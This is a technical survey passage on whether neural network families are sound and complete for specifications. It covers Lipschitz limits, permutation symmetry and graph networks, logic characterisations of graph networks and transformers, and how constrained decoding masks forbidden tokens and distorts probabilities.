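All these guarantees assume that the norms are at most 1, but a training penalty only brings them close to this bound. A common alternative divides each matrix by an estimate of its spectral norm from a few rounds of the *power method*, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose. This method never overestimates the norm, so the divided matrix may still have a norm slightly above 1. If each layer has norm 1.01, the product over fifty layers is 1.64. Neumayer and colleagues warn that many implementations are only approximate and may need correction after training. Anil and colleagues push all stretching factors of a matrix towards 1, using two or three iterations during training and fifteen or more at the end.

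Other methods compute each matrix from unrestricted parameters with a formula that guarantees the limit. The matrix exp(θ − θᵀ), for example, preserves lengths, so its norm is exactly 1 apart from rounding. Brau and colleagues point out that standard attention layers, which most language models use, have no slope limit because they multiply the input by itself. Norm limits on the matrices therefore don't make an ordinary transformer 1-Lipschitz.

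### A test for hidden restrictions

A reviewer can check whether a soundness proof also shows that every network in the family has some property the specification doesn't require. If it does, a single function that meets the specification but lacks that property is enough to show that the family is not exactly complete.

To refute approximate completeness as well, the property must define a closed set of functions, so that any limit of functions with the property also has it. Convexity meets this condition because a limit of convex functions is convex. The property "at most one piece with slope 1" can be lost in the limit, because slopes of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 on both sides of a bend approach 1 on both sides.

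| Design | Specification | Further property | Permitted function without it | Survives limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights, ReLU | monotone | convex | √x | yes |
| Non-negative weights, ReLU | monotone and convex | slopes never fall as inputs rise | max(x₁, x₂) | yes |
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid | monotone on the whole real line | bounded | x | yes |
| Non-negative weights, ReLU and mirror image | monotone | no rising creases | max(x₁, x₂) | no |
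| Row sums at most 1, ReLU | 1-Lipschitz | N(1) + N(−1) − 2N(0) is at most 1 | \|x\| | yes |
| Spectral norms at most 1, ReLU | 1-Lipschitz | at most one piece with slope 1 | \|x\| | no |

The test can only refute completeness, because a reviewer who finds no further property may have missed one. Proving completeness requires a construction, such as the grid for monotone functions or the chain of maxima for convex ones. The test also has to be repeated for the network size the engineer will build, since ICNNs can approximate every convex function when depth is unlimited but not at a fixed size.

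A network family cannot approximate a function if all its networks share a property that rules the function out, but poor training results are weaker evidence. In Anil and colleagues' experiments, ReLU networks with limited spectral norms failed to learn |x|, and seven years later Goujon proved that networks of this kind can approximate it. If the error stops falling, a designer should try more depth and a different training procedure, and look for a proof before concluding that the architecture is the cause.

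## Symmetry

A symmetry requirement specifies how the output must respond to a particular change in the input. For example, f(x₁, x₂) = f(x₂, x₁) requires the output to stay the same when two inputs are swapped. Sound and complete designs are better understood for symmetry than for any other kind of specification. Hevapathige and Seneviratne note that existing theory provides such designs for simple algebraic constraints like this one, but not for nonlinear differential constraints that interact with conservation laws. However, several popular symmetric designs are sound but can't approximate some of the functions the specification permits.

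### Invariance and equivariance

Suppose a network takes a list of temperatures from three sensors, such as (20, 21, 35), in arbitrary order. If the network outputs whether to raise an alarm, reordering the list must not change its output. If it instead marks faulty sensors and outputs (0, 0, 1) for this list, it must output (1, 0, 0) for (35, 20, 21), so that the mark moves with the reading.

The six reorderings of three items form a *group*. This is a set of transformations that includes doing nothing, the reverse of each member, and the result of performing any two members in succession. A *group action* is a rule that says what each transformation g does to each input x, and gx stands for the result. Sannai, Takai and Cordonnier (2024), in *Decomposition of Equivariant Maps via Invariant Maps*, define two requirements, which must hold for every x and every g:

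- invariance: f(gx) = f(x)
- equivariance: f(gx) = g f(x)

The alarm must be invariant and the fault marks equivariant. For lists, a designer can reduce equivariance to invariance. Sannai and colleagues show that the first output of an equivariant function determines all the others, because output i equals the first output after items 1 and i are swapped. The first output only has to stay the same when the other items are reordered.

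### Averaging over the group

Let N be an unrestricted network and |G| the number of transformations in the group. The average

F(x) = (1/|G|) · Σ N(gx), summed over every g in the group,

is invariant for every setting of N's weights. Replacing x with hx turns each term N(gx) into N(ghx). As g runs through the group, so does gh, so the terms are the same as before in a different order.

For equivariance, each term also reverses the transformation on the output:

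F(x) = (1/|G|) · Σ g⁻¹N(gx)

To check this, we substitute k = gh, which gives g⁻¹ = hk⁻¹. Then F(hx) is the average of hk⁻¹N(kx) over all k. This average equals hF(x) if h acts linearly on outputs, as reordering does.

Averaging is also approximately complete. Let f be a continuous invariant function, and choose N within ε of f on the domain. Maron, Fetaya and colleagues (2019), in *On the Universality of Invariant Networks*, write out the argument. Since f(x) = f(gx),

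|F(x) − f(x)| ≤ (1/|G|) · Σ |N(gx) − f(gx)| ≤ ε

The domain must contain gx whenever it contains x, because otherwise N could be far from f at gx. The same argument works for equivariance, because reordering a vector does not change its length. *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning* (2026) gives the result for every finite group that acts linearly and every continuous non-polynomial activation.

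For two inputs, the average is ½[N(x₁, x₂) + N(x₂, x₁)]. Suppose the target is x₁ + x₂ for inputs between 0 and 1, and N computes 1.1x₁ + 0.95x₂. The largest error of N is 0.1, at (1, 0). The average is 1.025(x₁ + x₂), whose largest error is 0.05, at (1, 1).

If N is already invariant, averaging doesn't change it. ReLU networks can compute every continuous piecewise linear function, so averaged ReLU networks of all sizes are sound and exactly complete for the invariant functions in that class.

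The drawback is that the program must run N once for each transformation, and n items have n! reorderings. Three items need 6 runs, ten need 3,628,800 and twenty need about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Sannai and colleagues cite a result that a well-chosen subset of the group is sometimes enough, which reduces the number of terms for graph networks from order n! to order n². An arbitrary subset, such as a random sample of orderings, generally destroys soundness, because reordering the input then changes which terms appear in the sum.

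If each item is a single number, sorting the list and passing it to an unrestricted network takes much less computation. Every ordering gives the same sorted list, so the design is sound. It is approximately complete because an invariant f has the same value on a list and on its sorted version. Items with several features are harder to sort. If the items are the points (0, 1) and (δ, 0), sorting by the first coordinate reverses their order as δ passes 0, so the network's output can jump. *Quantitative Approximation Rates for Group Equivariant Learning* (Siegel, Hordan and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that, for commonly used groups, there is no continuous rule for choosing one standard version of each input.

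### Layers with shared weights

Most designs build the symmetry into each layer instead. Ravanbakhsh (2020), in *Universal Equivariant Multilayer Perceptrons*, gives the rule for a linear layer: the weight from input j to output i must equal the weight from input g(j) to output g(i), for every g. Reorderings can take any item to any other, and any pair of different items to any other such pair. The weight matrix can therefore have only two different values, one on the diagonal and one everywhere else, and the layer has the form

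yᵢ = a·xᵢ + b·(x₁ + … + xₙ) + c

This map has three parameters, while an unrestricted layer for 100 items has 10,100. In practice, a layer contains many such maps side by side, called *channels*. Applying ReLU to each entry is also equivariant, and so is any sequence of equivariant steps. Adding up the final entries gives an invariant output, which proves soundness. The computation in a layer grows in proportion to n.

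The proof does not establish completeness, because equivariant layers may have more symmetry than the specification requires. Maron and colleagues give an example with *even* reorderings, which consist of an even number of swaps. Suppose the specification requires invariance only under these. With four or more items, even reorderings can take any pair of different items to any other pair. If a reordering that does this is odd, also swapping two of the remaining items makes it even. The weight-sharing rule therefore gives the same layers as it does for all reorderings, and the network is invariant under odd reorderings too.

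As a result, the network can't approximate the permitted function

V = (x₁ − x₂)(x₁ − x₃)(x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃)(x₂ − x₄)(x₃ − x₄)

V stays the same under even permutations but changes sign under a single swap. V is 12 at (0, 1, 2, 3) and −12 at (1, 0, 2, 3). The network gives both lists the same output, so its error is at least 12 on one of them.

Larger hidden layers remove this limit. For n items, a layer of *order* k holds a number for every list of k items, or nᵏ numbers per channel. Maron and colleagues prove that, for any group of reorderings, invariant networks are approximately complete if k can be as large as n(n − 1)/2. For the group of even reorderings, k must be at least (n − 2)/2. With twenty items, k must therefore be at least 9, and a layer of that order holds at least 512 billion numbers per channel.

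### Two triangles and a hexagon

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. The numbering of the nodes is arbitrary, so a property of the whole graph must be invariant under renumbering. In a *message-passing* network, each node holds a vector. Each layer computes a node's new vector from its old one and those of its neighbours, using the same weights at every node and ignoring the neighbours' order. The network then combines the vectors of all the nodes, again ignoring order, so its output is invariant under renumbering and the network is sound.

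A hexagon and a graph made of two separate triangles both have six nodes, and every node has two neighbours. If all the nodes start with the same vector v, then in the first layer every node in both graphs computes its new vector from its own v and its two neighbours' copies of v, so all twelve results are equal. The same is true in every later layer, so the network gives both graphs the same output, whatever its weights and depth.

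The hexagon has one connected piece and the pair of triangles has two. The number of pieces is an invariant function, but a message-passing network gives both graphs the same output, so its error is at least ½ on one of them. The number of triangles is 0 in the first graph and 2 in the second, so the error for that function is at least 1 on one of them. Message-passing networks are therefore not even approximately complete for invariance under renumbering.

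*Weisfeiler-Leman at the margin* (2024) uses this pair to show a limit of the *Weisfeiler–Leman test*, an older algorithm for comparing graphs. The test gives every node the same colour, then repeatedly recolours each node according to its own colour and its neighbours' colours. If the two graphs end up with different collections of colours, they are different graphs, and otherwise the test is inconclusive. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) proves that message-passing networks can distinguish only graphs that the test can distinguish, and that they match the test if their combining steps lose no information. Averaging the neighbours loses information because the average of u and w is also the average of u, u, w and w.

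One fix is to give each node a count of the triangles it belongs to. This separates the two graphs and does not depend on the numbering, so the network stays sound. Giving each node an arbitrary identifying number would also separate them, but the output could then change with the numbering. A more general fix is to keep a vector for every pair of nodes. According to *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026), one such design matches a stronger version of the test with memory proportional to n². The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (June 2026) reports that higher-order networks are not widely used because of the computation they require.

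### One hidden unit for every transformation

Ravanbakhsh proves that the family of networks with a single hidden layer is sound and approximately complete for continuous invariant functions, and for continuous equivariant ones, if the layer carries the *regular representation* of the group and the number of channels is unlimited. In this representation, each channel has one hidden unit for every transformation, and exactly one transformation takes any given unit to any other.

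For invariance under swapping two numbers, one channel consists of the units

σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b) and σ(w₂x₁ + w₁x₂ + b)

with the same output weight. Swapping the inputs exchanges the two units and leaves their sum unchanged. This is the averaging construction again, with its terms written as hidden units. The general proof works the same way, so the cost is also the same: n! units per channel for the reorderings of n items.

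For small groups, the number of hidden units is acceptable. A row of n pixels has n shifts if pixels that leave one end re-enter at the other, so each channel needs only n units. The hidden layer is then a convolution, the standard layer for images. A convolutional network with one hidden layer is therefore approximately complete for shifts if its filters are as wide as the image and wrap around at the edges. Maron and colleagues point out that convolutional layers commonly don't wrap around, so the networks are not exactly invariant to shifts.

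### Distinguishing inputs is not enough

Message passing is incomplete because it can't distinguish two graphs that the specification allows it to treat differently. *On Universality Classes of Equivariant Networks* (Pacini, Santin and colleagues, 2025) shows that this ability to distinguish inputs is not a reliable proxy for everything a symmetric network can compute, though researchers have often used it as one. The paper compares three families with one hidden layer, all invariant under reordering n numbers. In the table, S is the sum of the numbers and h is any continuous function, which the hidden units can approximate.

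| Each hidden unit receives | The family approximates | A permitted function it misses |
|---|---|---|
| one number | h(x₁) + … + h(xₙ) | (x₁ + … + xₙ)ⁿ, for n ≥ 2 |
| one number and the sum S | h(x₁, S) + … + h(xₙ, S) | x₁x₂⋯xₙ, for n ≥ 4 |
| all the numbers, with a unit for each ordering | every continuous invariant function | none |

All three families can distinguish any two lists that are not reorderings of each other. In any such pair, some value occurs more often in one list than in the other. For the first family, if h is 1 at that value and 0 at all the other values in the lists, the two sums differ. The other two families can approximate everything the first can, so they can distinguish the lists too.

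The first family nevertheless misses (x₁ + x₂)², because it adds up separate contributions and can't represent an interaction between two numbers. Let

D = f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

D is 0 for every function of the form h(x₁) + h(x₂), but it is 2 for (x₁ + x₂)². An approximation with error e changes D by at most 4e, so e is at least ½. The second family can represent (x₁ + x₂)² by using h(x, S) = S²/2.

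To show that the second family misses x₁x₂x₃x₄, Pacini and colleagues use derivatives along four directions:

- c₁ = (0, 1, 0, −1)
- c₂ = (0, 0, 1, −1)
- c₃ = (0, −1, 0, 1)
- c₄ = (1, −1, 0, 0)

Moving along cᵢ changes neither xᵢ nor S, so the derivative of h(xᵢ, S) along cᵢ is 0. Taking all four derivatives in succession therefore removes every such term, while doing the same to x₁x₂x₃x₄ gives 2. Replacing the derivatives with differences over steps of cᵢ gives a lower bound on the error. This uses 16 values of the function, so the error is at least 2/16 = ⅛ for some inputs between −2 and 1.

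With three numbers, the second family can approximate the product, because

6x₁x₂x₃ = S³ − 3S(x₁² + x₂² + x₃²) + 2(x₁³ + x₂³ + x₃³)

However, Pacini and colleagues show by a separate argument that it still misses some permitted function. With two numbers it misses none.

### When an extra head is enough

A *head* is an ordinary network that takes several invariant outputs as its inputs. Pacini, Petrache and colleagues (2025), in *On Universality of Deep Equivariant Networks*, prove that an invariant family with a head can approximate every continuous function that gives the same value to any two inputs the original family can't distinguish. This requires that the number of invariant outputs and the width of the head be unlimited. A head therefore makes all three families in the table approximately complete. It can't help a message-passing network distinguish the hexagon from the triangles,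 because the head receives the same numbers for both graphs.

Adding a head to the first family gives a well-known architecture called *Deep Sets*:

ρ(Φ(x₁) + … + Φ(xₙ))

Here Φ and ρ are ordinary networks, and Φ can have several outputs. For (x₁ + x₂)², Φ returns each number unchanged and ρ squares the sum.

Siegel and colleagues give a general construction for continuous invariant functions. A simplified version for two numbers between 0 and 1 divides the interval into ten cells, numbered 0 to 9, and sets Φ(x) = 3ᵏ if x is in cell k. For 0.12 and 0.87, the sum of the Φ values is 3¹ + 3⁸ = 6,564 in either order. The base-3 digits of this sum count the numbers in each cell, so ρ can recover the cells and return the target's value at their midpoints, 0.15 and 0.85. Each midpoint is within 0.05 of the original number, and smaller cells reduce the error. This Φ is discontinuous at the cell boundaries,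 so Siegel and colleagues replace it with a continuous ReLU network, which needs 2dn + 1 outputs for n items with d features each.

They also compare network sizes. For targets with limited slope and at least four items, Deep Sets needs about (1/ε)^(nd/2) parameters for an error of ε, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. With ten input numbers (nd = 10), halving the error multiplies the parameters by about 32. Unrestricted ReLU networks have the same rate, so building in the symmetry doesn't change the number of parameters needed at this level of detail. It does guarantee the symmetry and reduce the amount of data needed. An ordinary network can learn a symmetry from examples, but without the guarantee. Siegel and colleagues warn that a comparison without constants may be too coarse for networks of realistic size.

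### Equivariant outputs and depth

An equivariant network can distinguish every pair of inputs and still be unable to compute some equivariant functions. Pacini and colleagues consider networks that apply the same function f to each number in a list separately, so that the output is (f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)). With f(x) = x, different lists always give different outputs. But the first entry of the output is the same for (1, 2) and (1, 5), so the network can't subtract the list's average from each number, which is an equivariant task. Adding more layers of the same kind doesn't change this.

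The right criterion is therefore which inputs each output can distinguish by itself. Suppose a network is built from equivariant layers of one kind, which can pass their input on unchanged. Adding layers may let each output distinguish more inputs, but Pacini and colleagues show that this stops at some finite depth. Once that depth is reached, the family needs at most one more layer to approximate every continuous equivariant function consistent with what each output can distinguish. Finding this depth is difficult in general.

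A final layer that treats each entry separately gives the same result without the extra depth. For reordering, networks built from layers of the form a·xᵢ + b·S + c need only two hidden layers to be approximately complete for all continuous equivariant functions. All these theorems concern networks that can have any number of channels and that apply the activation to each entry separately. They don't guarantee that training will find the right weights.

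They also assume a finite group, but rotations in space form an infinite one, so a finite sum can't cover them all. One alternative, *frame averaging*, averages over a few orientations chosen based on the input, such as those that line up with its longest axes. Siegel and colleagues prove that some networks of this type can approximate all continuous functions that are invariant under both reordering and rigid motion. They caution that many popular rotation-equivariant designs may not be approximately complete unless the designer restricts the domain.

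## Logics and formal languages

A designer can also write a specification as a logical formula or as a *formal language*, a set of allowed strings. For some network families, researchers have proved that the networks compute exactly the yes/no functions that formulas of a particular logic define. H is then the set of these functions. An engineer usually wants something narrower, such as output that always follows the grammar of a data format, and enforces this by blocking forbidden text during generation.

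### Graph networks and graded modal logic

A message-passing network can label each node of a graph separately if it skips the final step of combining all the nodes. *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues, 2020) studies which yes/no labels such networks can compute when each node starts with one colour from a finite list. The matching logic is *graded modal logic*, whose formulas describe a node. The simplest formulas name the node's colour. If φ and ψ are formulas, so are "not φ", "φ and ψ", and "at least N neighbours satisfy φ", so the logic can express "red, with at least two blue neighbours".

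To turn a formula into a network, Barceló and colleagues give every node one number for each part of the formula, which should be 1 if that part is true at the node and 0 if it is false. With the activation σ(z) = min(1, max(0, z)), the layers compute:

- not φ: σ(1 − φ)
- φ and ψ: σ(φ + ψ − 1)
- at least N neighbours satisfy φ: σ(S − N + 1), where S is the sum of φ over the neighbours

The example formula has four parts: "red", "blue", "at least two blue neighbours" and the whole formula. For the third part, a node with three blue neighbours gets σ(3 − 2 + 1) = 1, and a node with one gets σ(1 − 2 + 1) = 0. Each layer computes the final value of at least one more part, so four layers are enough for graphs of any size.

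The proof in the other direction uses the *unravelling* of a node, which is the tree of all paths that start there. Every message-passing network gives the same label to two nodes with the same unravelling, such as a node of the hexagon and a node of the two triangles. Barceló and colleagues combine this with a theorem by Martin Otto about *first-order logic*, the standard logic of "every" and "some", applied here to nodes, colours and edges. The theorem implies that if a first-order formula has no equivalent in graded modal logic, it is true at one node and false at another with the same unravelling. No message-passing network can compute such a formula, whatever functions it uses to combine vectors.

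A graph neural network in which information travels only one edge per layer cannot compute the formula "this node is red, and the graph contains a green node" on every graph. In a chain of red nodes longer than the number of layers, recolouring the far end green should change the label of the first node, but the information doesn't reach it. Adding layers doesn't help if the green node is in a disconnected part of the graph.

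The match holds only among first-order properties. A message-passing network can also compute "more blue neighbours than red ones" as σ(B − R), where B and R are the two counts. No first-order formula defines this property, so if H is graded modal logic, the family is complete but not sound.

Cuenca Grau, Feng and Wałęga (2025), in *The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic*, close this gap by capping the counts. If more than k neighbours have the same vector, their networks count only k of them. With k = 3, five blue and four red neighbours have the same effect as three of each, so the network cannot detect that more are blue. The family of all such networks, with any cap k, computes exactly the formulas of graded modal logic. The networks with k = 1 compute exactly the formulas in that logic that never count beyond "at least one".

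The proof relies on a capped network producing only finitely many different vectors, however large the graph. The number can be huge. For nodes with two yes/no features and k = 2, Cuenca Grau and colleagues give a bound of 324 vectors after one layer and about 10¹⁵⁷ after two. Every trained network in the family therefore has an equivalent formula, but it may be too long to read.

Barceló and colleagues also studied networks with a *readout*, which gives every node the sum of all the vectors in the graph. These networks can compute every formula of the larger logic FOC2, which can count nodes anywhere in the graph but uses only two variables. In one experiment, the networks had to learn "red, and the graph contains a blue node" from 5,000 graphs. A single layer with a readout labelled every node correctly, even in test graphs larger than any in training. Seven-layer networks without readouts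 reached 89% accuracy on chain-shaped graphs, where answering "no" for every node would score about 80%.

Networks did not always learn the formulas that their family can represent. The family with readouts can compute a formula with three nested counting conditions, but the best network labelled only 82% of the training nodes correctly for that formula. On a real benchmark of protein interactions, readouts brought no improvement.

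### Transformers and star-free languages

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, read a string and hold a vector at each position. In an *attention* layer, each position computes a score for every position available to it and receives an average of their vectors, weighted by the softmax of the scores. A small ReLU network then updates the vector at each position separately.

Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, proved an exact match for a simplified transformer with these idealisations:

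- *Hard attention*: each position receives the vector of the single position with the highest score, with ties going to the latest one.
- *Strict masking*: a position receives vectors only from earlier positions, not from itself.
- *No position information*: the input at each position is its symbol, without its place in the string.

The network accepts or rejects the string according to the vector at the last position. It does no rounding, but the proof shows that the number of different vectors is still finite.

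A language is *star-free* if it can be built from single symbols with "or", "followed by" and "not", without an operator for unlimited repetition. The language (ab)*, which contains ab, abab, ababab and so on, is star-free even though it is usually written with a star. A non-empty string of a's and b's belongs to it unless the string starts with b, ends with a, or contains aa or bb. The language (aa)*, which contains every even-length string of a's, is not star-free.

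By a classical theorem, *linear temporal logic* (LTL) defines exactly the star-free languages. An LTL formula describes a position in a string. It is built from statements about the symbol at that position, using "and", "or", "not" and "φ since ψ", which is true if ψ held at some earlier position and φ has held at every position in between. For example, "# here, and b since #", evaluated at the last position, accepts the strings that end with a #, any number of b's, and another #. Full LTL also has a mirror image of "since" for later positions, but "since" alone is enough to define every star-free language.

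Yang and colleagues translate a formula into a transformer by giving each subformula one entry in the vector at each position. The entry is 1 if the subformula is true at that position and 0 if it is false. ReLU layers compute "and", "or" and "not". For "φ since ψ", an attention layer selects the most recent earlier position where φ is false or ψ is true, and copies the value of ψ from there. If ψ is true at that position, φ has held ever since, so the formula is true. If ψ is false there, φ is false too, so the formula is false because φ has not held continuously since any earlier position where ψ was true.

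To evaluate "b since #" at the end of the string a # b b #, the layer looks for the latest earlier position that has a # or lacks a b. This is the first #, so the layer copies 1. In # a b b #, it is the a, so the layer copies 0. If no earlier position qualifies, all the scores tie at 0 and the layer copies from a position that has no #, which gives the correct value, 0.

The translation from transformers to LTL works because hard attention copies one vector instead of mixing many. With two symbols, there are two possible vectors at the start. After one attention layer, a position's vector depends on its old vector and the one it received, if any, so there are at most 2 × 3 = 6 possibilities. After two layers there are at most 6 × 7 = 42. It is therefore enough to write one formula for each vector in each layer. A position that holds the vector u receives the vector v exactly when:

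- no earlier position holds a vector that scores higher than v does
- "(not T) since v" is true, where T means "holds v or a vector with the same score"

LTL can express both conditions, so one can build a formula for acceptance layer by layer. Yang and colleagues base both translations on B-RASP, a small programming language with the same operations as these transformers.

The match depends on details of the architecture. If a position can also receive its own vector, as in standard transformers, the network can't distinguish a string from the same string with one symbol doubled, so it can't recognise (ab)*. Adding position information as sine waves with rational frequencies enlarges the class of recognisable languages to include (aa)*, but the network still can't determine whether a string has an odd number of b's.

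The match also holds only if there is no limit on the number of layers. Yang and colleagues show that a transformer with k + 1 attention layers can recognise the strings of a's, b's and c's that contain k + 1 a's in a row when the c's are ignored, but a transformer with k layers can't.

### Soft attention and rounding

Real transformers use soft attention, which mixes vectors, and fixed precision, which rounds every number to a fixed number of bits. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, study transformers with both properties, keeping strict masking and leaving out position information. They prove that these transformers match only the part of LTL whose single time operator is "φ held at some earlier position". If H is the set of star-free languages, the family is now sound but incomplete.

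The limit comes from rounding. Softmax weights add up to 1, so if the smallest positive number the computer can store is 0.001, only about 1,000 weights can be nonzero. When too many positions share the top score, all their weights round to zero. Even "φ held earlier" then needs two attention layers. The table shows Li and Cotterell's construction in the extreme case where attention can cover only one position:

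| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First layer: φ held earlier | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| φ and the first layer's answer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second layer: the row above held earlier | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First or second layer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first layer fails at positions 4 and 5, where φ has already held twice. The third row always has few enough 1s for attention to cover, so the second layer supplies the missing answers.

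Li and Cotterell give an equivalent description in terms of automata, machines that move between finitely many states as they read a string. A transformer of this kind can recognise a language exactly when some automaton for that language never returns to a state it has left. It therefore cannot recognise (ab)*, because an automaton for (ab)* has to alternate between two states. It also cannot recognise "ends with b", though it can recognise "starts with b".

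Their experiments agree with the theorem. They trained transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500 symbols, with 15 runs for each language. For all five languages inside the class, the best run was 100% accurate. For the seven outside it, the best run's accuracy was between 52% and 90%. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time, reached 100% on all twelve, so the training data were sufficient. Some transformer runs fell short of 100% even for languages inside the class, and the average accuracy for "contains an a" was 89%.

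*Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (Li and Cotterell, 2026) restores some of the lost languages with a small change to the architecture, adding attention that covers only the last few positions. A window of one position adds the operator "φ held at the previous position", which is enough for (ab)* and "ends with b" but not for correctly nested brackets up to depth two. Larger windows are weaker because the network can then detect only whether φ held somewhere in the window. Models that used both kinds of attention, with a window of one, also predicted ordinary English text best.

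Where rounding takes place also affects which languages a transformer can recognise. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) shows that transformers that round everywhere except inside attention match C-RASP, a language of programs that count how often a condition has held so far and compare the counts. These programs can recognise aⁿbⁿ, some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, which no finite automaton can do. In Li and Cotterell's experiment, which used ordinary 32-bit numbers, the best transformer scored only 83% on this language.

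| Transformer | Exact match | (ab)* | aⁿbⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard attention, strict masking | LTL (star-free languages) | yes | no |
| Hard attention, positions can receive their own vector | star-free languages unaffected by doubling a symbol | no | no |
| Soft attention, everything rounded | LTL with "earlier" only | no | no |
| The same with added attention to the previous position | LTL with "earlier" and "previous" | yes | no |
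| Soft attention, no rounding inside attention | C-RASP | yes | yes |

*Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) also proves that a logic matches floating-point transformers that use separate networks to read the input and write the output. None of these results exactly describes a typical commercial language model. Such models use position encodings whose effect Li and Cotterell could not characterise in logic. In their 2026 experiments, however, two popular encodings did not make up for missing local attention.

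Practical models also have a maximum input length, which changes which languages they can recognize. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) constructs a hard-attention transformer with r + 2 layers that simulates any given finite automaton on strings of up to 2ʳ − 1 symbols. Twelve layers are therefore enough for strings of up to 1,023 symbols, even for regular languages that are not star-free. The transformer receives each symbol's position number as part of its input.

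### A whole logic and one chosen formula

Each exact match is between a whole family and a whole logic. Every hard-attention transformer of the kind above recognises some star-free language, but not necessarily the one the designer wants. For any formula φ, the family contains a network that computes φ and another that computes "not φ", and training can produce either of them or something else. If the specification is "accept exactly the strings in (ab)*", then H contains one function. The family is complete for this specification because one of its networks computes that function, but it is far from sound because it also contains networks that compute other functions.

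An exact match between a network family and a logic is most useful for ruling out a design. If the task needs a language outside the class, no amount of training data will make a network in that family correct on strings of every length. The translations can also produce weights directly from a chosen formula. The resulting network is correct, but that guarantee no longer holds after further training. To make chosen axioms hold for every setting of the weights, a designer has to derive the architecture from those axioms.

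These theorems also leave open how large the network must be. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) proves that C-RASP programs for a certain retrieval task must grow exponentially with a parameter m of the task, and that 2ᵐ counting operations are enough. It also proves exponential growth for transformers with uniform attention. A language can therefore be in the class but require a network too large to build.

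### Masking forbidden tokens

Li and Cotterell also trained transformers to generate strings. For one language outside the class, the best run produced an allowed next symbol 98.3% of the time. If errors were independent, about 18% of 100-symbol strings would be error-free.

A language model generates text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) describes this formally. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program draws one, adds it to the text and repeats until it draws a special end token. Softmax makes every probability positive, except where rounding produces a zero. An ordinary language model can therefore produce any string, whatever its weights, so it is unsound for every specification that forbids a string.

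*Constrained decoding* adds a mask before each draw. A checker sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero, and the program rescales the others so that they add up to 1. A token is forbidden if no allowed string begins with the text so far followed by that token. The end token is forbidden unless the text so far is itself an allowed string. For a decoder of this kind, the two properties are:

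- soundness: every finished string is allowed
- completeness: the model can still produce every allowed string

Completeness here concerns the strings that one model can produce with fixed weights, rather than the functions that a family can compute as its weights vary.

An exact mask makes the decoder sound and complete. The decoder is sound because generation can finish only at an allowed string. It is complete because the mask keeps every token of an allowed string and each token has positive probability, so their product, the probability of the whole string, is also positive. Both properties hold for any weights, so the mask is a hard constraint.

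Practical systems can lose soundness or completeness. A program that stops at a length limit may leave the text incomplete and invalid, such as half a file in JSON, a common data format. Many programs also discard all but the most likely tokens before sampling, which can make some allowed strings impossible to generate. A checker that is too strict can also exclude allowed strings, while one that is too lenient may let the text reach a point where no continuation can produce an allowed string.

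Parsers routinely check code against a grammar, but programming languages also have type rules, such as a ban on storing text in a variable meant for numbers. Type rules are harder to check on unfinished code. Suppose a number must come next and the model has written *name*, a variable that contains text. The checker can't reject this yet, because the model may extend it to *name.length*, which is a number. The checker must determine whether some continuation would have the right type.

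*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) builds such a checker, first for a small typed language and then for TypeScript. In tests on writing, translating and repairing code, the type constraints more than halved compilation errors across a range of models and consistently increased the share of programs that worked correctly. Some compilation errors remained. An exact mask for everything the compiler checks would have left none in finished programs, so the constraints either missed some rules or left some programs unfinished.

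### How masking distorts probabilities

A mask can be sound and complete and still change which allowed strings are likely. Suppose a model writes two tokens, each 0 or 1, and only 00 and 11 are allowed. The first token is 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1. The model writes another 0 after a 0 with probability 0.01, and another 1 after a 1 with probability 0.9.

| String | Model without a mask | Model, given that the string is allowed | Model with a mask |
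|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.9% | 9.1% | 90% |
| 01 | 89.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 9% | 90.9% | 10% |

Either first token can lead to an allowed string, so the mask leaves the first draw unchanged and 0 comes up 90% of the time. The mask then forces a second 0, although the model gives it a very low probability. Without the mask, the allowed string 11 is ten times as likely as 00, but with the mask the model produces 00 nine times out of ten.

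Drawing complete strings without a mask and discarding the forbidden ones gives the correct probabilities. Here this takes about ten attempts on average, because 9.9% of strings are allowed. For long strings with strict rules, the allowed share can be so small that almost every attempt fails.

A faster correction requires the probability that each choice will lead to an allowed string. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) calls this probability the *expected future grammaticality* and attributes the idea to work on grammar-aligned decoding by Park and colleagues. In the example, it is 0.01 after a 0 and 0.9 after a 1. Multiplying the first-token probabilities by these numbers gives 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which are in the correct ratio of one to ten. In general, computing the expected future grammaticality exactly would mean adding up the probabilities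 of all possible continuations, and there are far too many.

Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, learns the correction by recording each forbidden string it draws and subtracting that string's probability before later draws, according to *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024). If it first draws 01, the weight of an initial 0 falls from 0.9 to 0.9 − 0.891 = 0.009, and the chance of 00 among the remaining strings is 8.3%. After it also draws and removes 10, the chance is 9.1%, the exact value. With longer strings, ASAp can be as slow as discarding, because the number of forbidden strings it has to find grows exponentially.

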